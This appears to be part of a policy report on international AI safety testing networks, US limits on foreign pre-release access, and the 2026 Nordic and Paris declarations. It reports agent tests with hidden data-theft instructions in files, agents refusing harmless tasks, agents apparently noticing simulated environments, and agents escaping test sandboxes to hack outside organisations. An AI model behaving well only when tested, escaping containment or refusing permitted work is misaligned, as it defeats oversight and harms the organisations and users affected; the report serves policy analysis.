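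In July 2025 the network published its third and largest exercise, on AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The United States was again not listed as a participant. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. France and Kenya supplied some of the tasks. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.

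*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved acceptably in an average of about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. These figures are far below those from the second exercise, but they overstate the danger because agents often failed by refusing harmless tasks or being unable to do them. AI graders were again unreliable, disagreeing with people in roughly a quarter of cases. In at least seven English-language cases, agents seemed to realise that their surroundings were simulated. This is more worrying for testers, because an agent that can tell a test from real work might behave well only in the test.

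Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand of the joint testing exercise, which aimed to make results comparable. Its institute worked with the EU's AI Office and Australia to run two open-weight models through 119 tasks, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test machines had affected between 13% and 40% of the failed tasks, so the scores may have been too low. The testers also varied "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found that high values worsened only one model's results. Seah and colleagues identify that model as Model E, but UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, identifies it as Model F. The discrepancy is probably a clerical slip.

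Since then, members have also worked in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested how agents leak data during ordinary use, and Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share research findings. In July 2026 the whole network, still including the United States, met in Seoul and completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's full ability and keeping usable records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to address agents next. Governments that signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026 recognised that the network could help make results comparable across countries.

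### What an institute needs to test a frontier model

Most of the models in the joint tests were open-weight, so the institutes could run them without the developer's help. The leading American models are closed, and outsiders can test them before release only with the developer's permission. Ordinary access after release is a poor substitute because the model is already in use and its safeguards make it hard to find out what it could do without them.

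Computing power is partly within a government's control. In the cybersecurity tests, each model had ten attempts at each of 119 tasks and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, or nearly three billion tokens in total under one set of conditions. An institute can buy or rent the chips to run an open-weight model at this scale, but a closed model normally runs on hardware its developer controls, so the developer also has to provide the capacity.

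A government can more easily secure staff without foreign permission, provided it can pay them. About 70 people contributed to the third exercise, including security specialists and native speakers of the test languages. Institutes with fewer people have to be selective. France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with quick tests and testing further only where those reveal something.

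How much the institutes keep secret is open to negotiation. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods, but would withhold jailbreaking techniques and test questions on weapons or hacking because publishing them could help attackers. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Britain's AI minister (Narayan, 2026) declined to give a "running commentary" on which models UK AISI was testing. US rules matter to the partners of CAISI, which has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether CAISI could still publish its findings.

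### Britain's access to American models

Britain is better placed than any other member to count on access to American models, because its institute has the most money and long-standing relationships with developers. In April 2024 the institute signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release that year and passed the results to the Americans. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to a question about making tests before release compulsory, Narayan (2025) said that the institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025 and worked in "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

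This access benefits other countries because the institute publishes much of what it finds. In spring 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that governments do not want to depend on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments. A public British evaluation gives them another source. The network also used Britain's testing software, Inspect, in the first exercise and its statistical methods in the third. A country with a small institute can use both without an agreement with a developer.

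The arrangement came under strain in the second half of 2026. The institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June, shortly before the American order suspending foreign access. Semafor reported that over the summer, the White House began asking developers to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government would also have to approve developers' lists of trusted partners for such models, although officials described participation as voluntary.

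On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. It was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI had been unable to test before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior American official explained that "they're American companies".

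The Trump administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Narayan. On 12 October he announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

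The American government wanted to review models first because it hoped to secure its own systems before more people, even allies, could use a model that was good at breaking into them. Little would be lost if Britain still received each model some weeks before release. But if the American review took up all of that time, British testers could no longer persuade a developer to fix a problem before the public had the model.

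Britain regained its access through diplomacy, which suggests that a useful institute gives an ally some influence in Washington. Kenya or Singapore could not expect the same treatment. Developers may be more willing than their government to share access. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, one policy advocate said people working on frontier models in California were "very concerned" about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to step in, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. This is second-hand evidence about employees, who do not decide what their companies share.

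### Could the network work without the United States?

Without the United States, the network's remaining members could continue much of their present work, including developing methods, training staff and checking one another's results. The second and third testing exercises were larger than the first, even though no American institute was listed as a participant in either. The testers relied on American work, including CAISI's version of one cybersecurity benchmark, but that code is public.

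Members could also test open-weight models thoroughly, including Chinese ones, without permission from the United States or China. Since the best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones, the tests would give governments a late but fairly concrete idea of what frontier models could do. The tests would not show whether a particular American model had a dangerous flaw or whether its safeguards worked. Members would have to use the released product to find that out, and the June suspension showed that the American government could cut off even this access.

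Other countries could not test closed American models before release if Washington insisted on withholding them. American membership of the network does not prevent this. The United States was still a member in July 2026, and by September its government was asking companies to keep models from the network's coordinator. The United States would therefore do less harm by formally leaving the network and letting developers share their models than by staying and banning sharing.

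The other members could reduce the risk by seeking their own agreements with developers, so that they don't all rely on Britain for independent assessments of unreleased models. This would not help if the US government blocked all such agreements. A country could go further by passing a law that makes access for testers a condition of selling a model there. But a developer whose own government forbade it to share the model with those testers would have to keep the model out of that market or break one country's law.

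## The Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a declaration called *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It is less than 300 words long, and 22 leaders signed it at the launch. The signatories wanted independent evaluation of frontier models before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and for UN member states to study whether to create a new international institution. That same month, the White House was asking developers to keep new models from British testers. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in a country that signed the declaration.

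### How the Call came about

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Developers normally test hacking skills in a closed environment so that agents can't reach real systems. The incidents exposed weaknesses in these precautions as well as worrying behaviour by the models. Earlier declarations had relied mostly on forecasts, but governments now had actual break-ins to respond to.

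The warnings from inside the AI industry came in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow development. Within days, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk of xAI had also called for a slowdown.

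Støre found it striking that three company leaders were warning about their own businesses. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that he was in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response and was ready to discuss it at the UN General Assembly the following week. The Call came out on 21 September, on the sidelines of the assembly in New York and three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed it the same day, along with the first brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI.

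The short timetable probably explains some of the text's brevity. The company heads had just requested a slowdown, but the leaders did not ask for one. They noted warnings that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks, but none of their demands concerns speed. Støre went a little further in his own remarks. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that he wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that kept them under control. Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and preferred cooperation.

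### The three demands

The full text is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). After a short account of the risks, the leaders make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified independent people with "sufficient access to assess risks".
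2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

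The demand on companies is stricter than the Seoul commitments in one respect. Those commitments let a developer decide when it is appropriate to take account of outside evaluations, and the signatories of the Call want to remove that choice. But they address the demand to companies, and only a government can make a test legally mandatory, for example by making it a condition of sale. As of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues had found no such binding duty in any jurisdiction they surveyed outside the EU.

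Leaders or ministers from six of the countries without such a duty signed the Call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Their governments would need new laws to make testing compulsory and would have to decide who counts as a qualified evaluator. Three days before the launch, Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation. An evaluator chosen by the developer or a government institute with its own budget might satisfy the wording of the Call. Similarly, "sufficient access" could mean ordinary use of the finished product or weeks with a version that has no safeguards.

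The leaders did not say what should happen when a model fails. The Call has no equivalent to the companies' promise at Seoul to abandon a model they cannot make safe enough. It also focuses on the period before deployment, although the summer's break-ins happened while developers were running tests. Mandatory testing would not have prevented them unless someone had also checked that the testing environment was secure.

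Shared incident reporting responds more directly to what happened in the summer, but the signatories did not define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A successful attack on another company would surely count. It is less clear whether an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment would count, though it could be a useful early warning. Governments can also share only the incidents they know about, and Kenya's government, for instance, would normally hear of an incident in a Californian laboratory from the company or the US government, neither of which is a party to the Call.

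The thresholds are the vaguest part of the Call. It names no dangerous abilities, whereas ministers at Seoul named two, and it does not assign anyone to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Testers in different countries can get quite different scores from the same model, so states would have to agree on a test and how to run it, as well as on a threshold score. They would also have to decide who could call the meeting and what the governments could do once they met.

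Some press summaries made the proposed institution sound stronger than it is. The fact box in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's report, from the news agency NTB, describes it as summoning states that cross the limits. The Call itself proposes a meeting when a threshold is crossed, without accusing any state. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks. The leaders wrote only that it should set standards and "enable verification", which could mean helping states to check on one another.

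### Who signed and who did not

The list of 21 September 2026 has 22 names, including leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission.

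Most of the differences between press counts come from these last three signatures. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. The Straits Times counts Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries, which is the same list. The Dutch government published the text on 22 September, and *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts one more country. Counting Finland twice would explain the difference, though another government may have joined overnight.

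It is also imprecise to describe von der Leyen's signature as the EU's. Only eight of the 27 member states had their own leader on the list, and France, Italy and Poland were among those that did not. Her support is still valuable because the Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea were absent from the launch. The signatories therefore had little direct authority over frontier developers. Of the sixteen companies that first agreed to the Seoul commitments, three have their headquarters in countries that signed the Call: Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands has more leverage over the industry through ASML's chipmaking machines, but the Call does not mention chips or any other means of pressure.

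The signatories were also short of testing capacity. Only four of the nine countries in the international testing network signed (Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore), and Britain, which has the largest institute outside the United States, did not. The countries that did not sign may not have opposed the text, since it was prepared so quickly. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and France was due to present its own declaration in November.

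### The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in remarks to the Norwegian newspaper VG, Anews reported. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The Soviet Union was sceptical at first but helped negotiate the agency's statute, and both superpowers were members when it began work in 1957.

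Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a country without nuclear weapons has to declare all its nuclear material and keep accounts of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit the declared sites, compare the material with the accounts and take samples. They attach seals that show tampering and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to notice quickly if a "significant quantity" has gone missing, which is roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

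This system had a serious gap, since a country could work at sites it had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had done this. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each country chooses whether to accept it. If the agency finds that a country has broken its obligations, its board can report the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

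Parts of this would carry over to AI. The IAEA inspects privately owned plants because their governments have agreed to let inspectors in and can require the owners to cooperate. An AI agency could inspect companies in the same way. Training a frontier model also takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so the largest data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors with access to just the United States and China would cover most of the world's computing power.

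Finding the chips would be easier than checking how they had been used. Plutonium in the wrong place is suspicious in itself, but the same chip can train a dangerous model one day and serve ordinary customers the next. Inspectors would need to know what the chips had computed, and companies and governments would be reluctant to show them. The finished model is even harder to control, because anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them. AI also has no equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium. The closest would be a score on a test of dangerous abilities, but testers don't yet get consistent scores.

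The political difference is probably more important. In the 1950s the countries that had nuclear technology wanted to share it without spreading the bomb, so they offered other countries help in return for inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept that bargain. Its five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. The governments behind the Call want nearly the reverse. Their countries have no frontier developers, and they want checks on the countries that do. An AI agency that copied the nuclear rules too closely would hardly inspect California, though it would inspect Norway and Kenya thoroughly.

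The IAEA therefore depended on superpower support. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they could agree on inspections that applied mainly to those countries. The United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. That could support an agreement on security or on open-weight models, but it gives neither government an obvious reason to let foreigners examine its own best laboratories. The UN General Assembly could vote to create a modest body without either country's support. That body could publish standards and hold meetings, but it would have no right to enter an American or Chinese data centre.

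Time is another difficulty. Three and a half years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the agency's founding, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. AI models improve so quickly that a threshold negotiated at that speed would be out of date long before anyone enforced it.

The IAEA offers a more encouraging precedent for sharing incident reports. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September the agency's members had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them across borders. It came into force the following month. The Soviet Union, which had been slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl, also signed. Notification requires much less of a government than inspection does, and the need for it was clear after Chernobyl. The hacking incidents of July 2026 did far less damage, so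 governments may be less willing to act quickly.

### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board". The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the banking crisis and which Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, before he entered politics. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It watches for dangers to the financial system and coordinates standards, and its members review one another's progress. It has no inspectors, and its decisions are not legally binding, so each country applies the standards through its own law.

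A technology board on this pattern would be easier to set up than an AI version of the IAEA, because it would need no treaty and the United States would not have to admit foreign inspectors. American officials could examine American developers and discuss the results with their counterparts. The financial board also addresses the problem of size by publishing an annual list of the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, which national regulators then hold to stricter requirements. A technology board could publish a comparable list of frontier developers, which would be short.

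The financial model depends on regulators who already have power at home, though. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's books and restrict its business, while most AI institutes have no such powers over developers. A technology board would at first coordinate bodies with little authority. Its usefulness would also depend on American and Chinese membership, as an inspectorate's would, although joining would require much less of the two governments. The two designs could serve different parts of the Call. A board could handle common standards and incident reports fairly soon, while verification would need something closer to Støre's agency.

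### Criticism and follow-up

The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such an appeal would change. He conceded that the question was fair, and answered that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the leading research. This defence is modest but reasonable. The Call creates no agency or testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, so its value depends on what the signatories do next.

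Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misidentified the problem and that governments were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate and that the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch.

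He is right about the delay, and the Call does not prevent signatories from enforcing existing law. The Commission in particular could act without waiting for the UN. Hacking laws may be less useful than he suggests, because they usually require proof of intent, which prosecutors would struggle to establish against a company whose agent escaped from a test. In addition, the most obvious place to prosecute an American executive is the United States, which did not sign the Call. Stricter enforcement would help most if combined with the incident reports proposed in the Call, because regulators cannot punish break-ins that nobody has disclosed.

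Norway and Finland held a follow-up meeting online on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. At least eleven of those countries had therefore not been on the launch list. One was Romania, represented by its foreign minister. Taking part did not amount to signing the call. Støre reported a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested countries are to study how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania offered to share its expertise, particularly in thematic groups, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026).

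Norway has also begun to work with Britain, the most important middle power that did not sign the call. On 12 November, Micaelsen and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed to look for ways their countries' international initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also includes plans for UK AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, to share good testing practices and knowledge of what advanced models can do. This could give Norway some of the expertise that the signatories lacked in September, though the ministers committed only to "explore" cooperation. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that the Norwegian government was working on a new AI safety strategy in October.

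Before a meeting of EU leaders on AI in November, Finland joined Estonia, another signatory, in asking for EU-wide measures to deal with serious AI incidents. They also wanted Europe to invest in its own frontier models and to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently. Hungary, which had not signed the Call at its launch, had proposed more specific arrangements in October, as Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reported. It wanted a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators who had already passed security checks.

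## The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Seven weeks after the Norwegian and Finnish Call, France followed with a longer declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it alongside governments, whereas at Seoul governments and companies had made their promises in separate texts. The US government did not sign, so the declaration is a test of how much other countries can gain by dealing directly with American developers.

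### The meeting at the Élysée

About fifty people took part, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. Executives from seven companies also joined, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part too, though the United States did not sign.

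The talks continued a discussion from the G7 summit at Évian in June. Five days before G7 leaders met AI executives over lunch there, Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Macron was glad that American officials recognised the danger of such models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". At the lunch, Altman asked for an international forum that would set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give countries a place to cooperate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also attended, but Google did not sign the declaration in November.

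No EU official appeared on the French list of participants. The German news agency dpa-AFX asked in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* whether Macron was bypassing the EU. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so France, Finland and the Netherlands cannot carry out everything in the Paris Call through their national regulators alone.

### Firm promises and qualified ones

The declaration has three parts: a common framework for evaluating models, responsibility for each actor according to its role, and the sharing of information about incidents. Its wording varies a great deal in strength (full text in Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

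| Subject | What the signatories promised | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Governments, researchers and developers will establish shared ways to evaluate models and manage their risks | No deadline |
| Test results | They will publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline or required level of detail |
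| Shutdown | Developers will put in place ways to restrict, pause or shut down models, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for concerns about systemic risks | Concerns must rest on "reasonable grounds" |
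| Large-scale damage | Governments will work out who is responsible, including when harm crosses borders | They only "recognize the need" for this |
| Incident mechanism | Signatories will consider a new arrangement for cooperation | They are only "exploring whether" it would help |

The promise on shutdown is the most concrete. It includes training and internal use, which goes beyond the September Call's focus on tests before deployment. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer were still being tested, so a reliable way to stop them would have been useful. The promise is limited to operations within a developer's control. This limit is hard to avoid, because a developer cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

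However, the companies promised only to have a switch. They did not say when they would use it, and no outside body can order them to. The Seoul commitments partly fill this gap for Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which had promised there to stop developing any model that they could not make safe enough, but each company still judges for itself whether a model is safe enough.

The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker, with three qualifications in a single sentence. A developer that already works with Britain's AI Security Institute could claim to comply without changing anything. Another could say that testing was not appropriate for its model. The reference to existing arrangements may also allow the American government to review a model before foreign testers see it. Some accounts of the meeting omitted these qualifications. ABC Color, summarizing the French announcement,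 reported simply that developers undertake to make evaluation by independent experts easier.

In another, much more strictly worded passage, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. The commitment applies throughout a model's life and is not qualified by "where appropriate". However, it requires little until a national authority has a standard, and binding duties of this kind are still rare outside the EU. It is also unclear which country's standards apply when a company trains a model in California and sells it in Oslo. The passage could become important if a country such as Canada or Japan adopted a demanding standard, since the companies have already agreed in principle to comply.

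On incidents, the signatories mention both serious failures and "material precursor signals of serious harm". An agent's failed attempt to escape from a test environment could be such a signal, whereas the September Call left it unclear whether near misses would count. The Paris signatories also envisage companies warning one another as well as governments. They committed to information sharing in general but only "recognize the value" of common categories and timely reports, and no company has to report a particular event by a particular time. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* compares the scheme to an aircraft's black box, with records of an AI system's instructions, tools and intermediate decisions. Investigators would want such records, but the declaration does not require anyone to keep them.

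The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has one cautious sentence on open-weight models. In it, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Several signatories have a direct interest in that balance, since Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing them.

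The published versions differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch page include verification among the areas where participants want immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. Canada published its page about an hour before France did, so it may have used an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the versions sets out a way to verify anything.

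### The signatories

The Canadian page lists the signatories as of 9 November. Six were countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten were companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four were research and civil society groups, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The declaration remained open to other signatories.

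The Dutch government's page of 10 November lists nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined the original six countries, but the page omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. It gives no reason, and Stanciuc still counted ten companies that evening, so the omission may be a mistake. Macron later spoke of 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders. Neither list matches those figures, and he may have been counting later endorsements or people who took part without signing.

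On the evening of the meeting, Macron wrote that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on three priorities, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But the first list of signatories did not include three of the governments whose leaders had attended, and the United States has not signed.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that China, Google and Meta were also missing at the launch. None of them is on the Dutch list, and by early December there was no public sign that they or the United States had joined. Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI are not on either list. Only five of the sixteen companies that first agreed to the Seoul commitments signed in Paris. Many of the companies that did sign do not build frontier models. Synthesia, for example, makes AI video, and Black Forest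 Labs is known for image generation. The declaration's direct effect on frontier AI therefore depends mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic.

The nine governments are a strong group for their size. Five had signed the September Call at its launch, but France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had not. Britain and Japan both have established testing institutes. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, offered the Japanese institute's expertise and called for more exchanges on risk assessment, but insisted that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

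### Companies that sign without their government

A coalition that waited for the US government to join might wait a long time. At the UN in September, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI. If American developers sign without their government, other governments get a promise directly from the organisations whose conduct they want to change. A signature from the US government would have been only a first step towards such a promise.

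Once a company has signed, foreign governments can quote its promise back to it when it falls short. They can also copy the promise into law, as legislators have begun to do with the Seoul safety frameworks, and the company will find it hard to argue that a duty it accepted in Paris is impossible to carry out. The Paris text also focuses less on the developer's home government than the Seoul commitments did. Its company signatories endorsed reporting between companies and governments in general, which could include those of Norway or Canada.

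American law takes precedence over the Paris Call, so signing the declaration would not have helped Anthropic resist the June order to suspend foreign access to its models. Some of the Call's promises are more exposed to this kind of pressure than others. A developer can build a shutdown mechanism or protect staff who report dangers without anyone's permission, and it can usually publish a model's known risks too. But the US government can stop it from giving foreign evaluators an unreleased model or telling other governments about a security flaw.

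Competition between developers is another limit. If evaluation or disclosure delayed OpenAI's releases, the declaration would not oblige Google or Meta to take the same steps. Companies could therefore sign most easily when the promises required little of them, which may help explain the qualified wording. They also had reasons to sign, since the declaration calls for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and for legal certainty about large-scale damage, both of which developers would welcome.

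Macron took the same approach in 2018, when he launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. Microsoft, Google and Facebook supported it, but the US government did not join until three years later. The companies' signatures had kept American industry involved in the meantime, but the election of a new president probably did more to bring the government in. The 2018 declaration was also non-binding, so it is a better precedent for widening a coalition than for enforcing its promises.

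### Criticism of the declaration

The declaration contains no sanctions, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc's report noted that it also contained no shared limits on risk. Without limits that apply to every developer, OpenAI and Anthropic can publish comparable test results and still draw different conclusions about whether a model is safe to release.

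In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, called the declaration's content "what we need". But he argued that it would never work without regulators and people to follow it up, since voluntary promises had failed before. Diario Huarpe identified a related problem with access to AI systems, which developers control for now. Researchers say they need deep access to judge a system properly, while companies worry about exposing sensitive data and vulnerabilities.

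These criticisms of the text are correct, but the signatories could answer that it was only a beginning. They agreed to create a common framework for managing risk, which could include shared limits. Two AI safety organizations, SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero, signed the declaration. Sanctions would have to come from national or EU law in any case. Macron also wants to tie market access to the principles, which would give companies a commercial reason to follow them.

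The weakness of this answer is that governments have postponed defining thresholds before. Ministers at Seoul planned to define them within months but did not. The Paris signatories set no date. Their differences may also make it hard to agree on shared limits, given Takaichi's view that each state could choose its own approach. An early test will be whether the public repository appears and contains results that a company would have preferred to keep private.

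### Britain's pledge at the United Nations

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had announced a more ambitious plan before the Paris meeting. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he spoke hours after Trump had promised to encourage AI and "not rein it in". Burnham planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue this. He thought Britain was well placed because it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU and worked with China, India and Brazil.

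He also wanted technology companies to sign up to the rules, which Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* described as even harder than persuading governments. Officials had already told developers that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. LBC reports that the government had threatened to legislate if companies were not transparent.

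Burnham's position was awkward because Britain had not signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call the day before. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said its signatories were Britain's "natural allies" and that Burnham should have joined them. Jones thought the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because Britain's institute had special access to American models. Burnham replied in effect that his G20 plan would bring together initiatives such as Norway's. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also noted Britain's absence, but argued that it could strengthen its position by coordinating other middle powers while leading on AI security.

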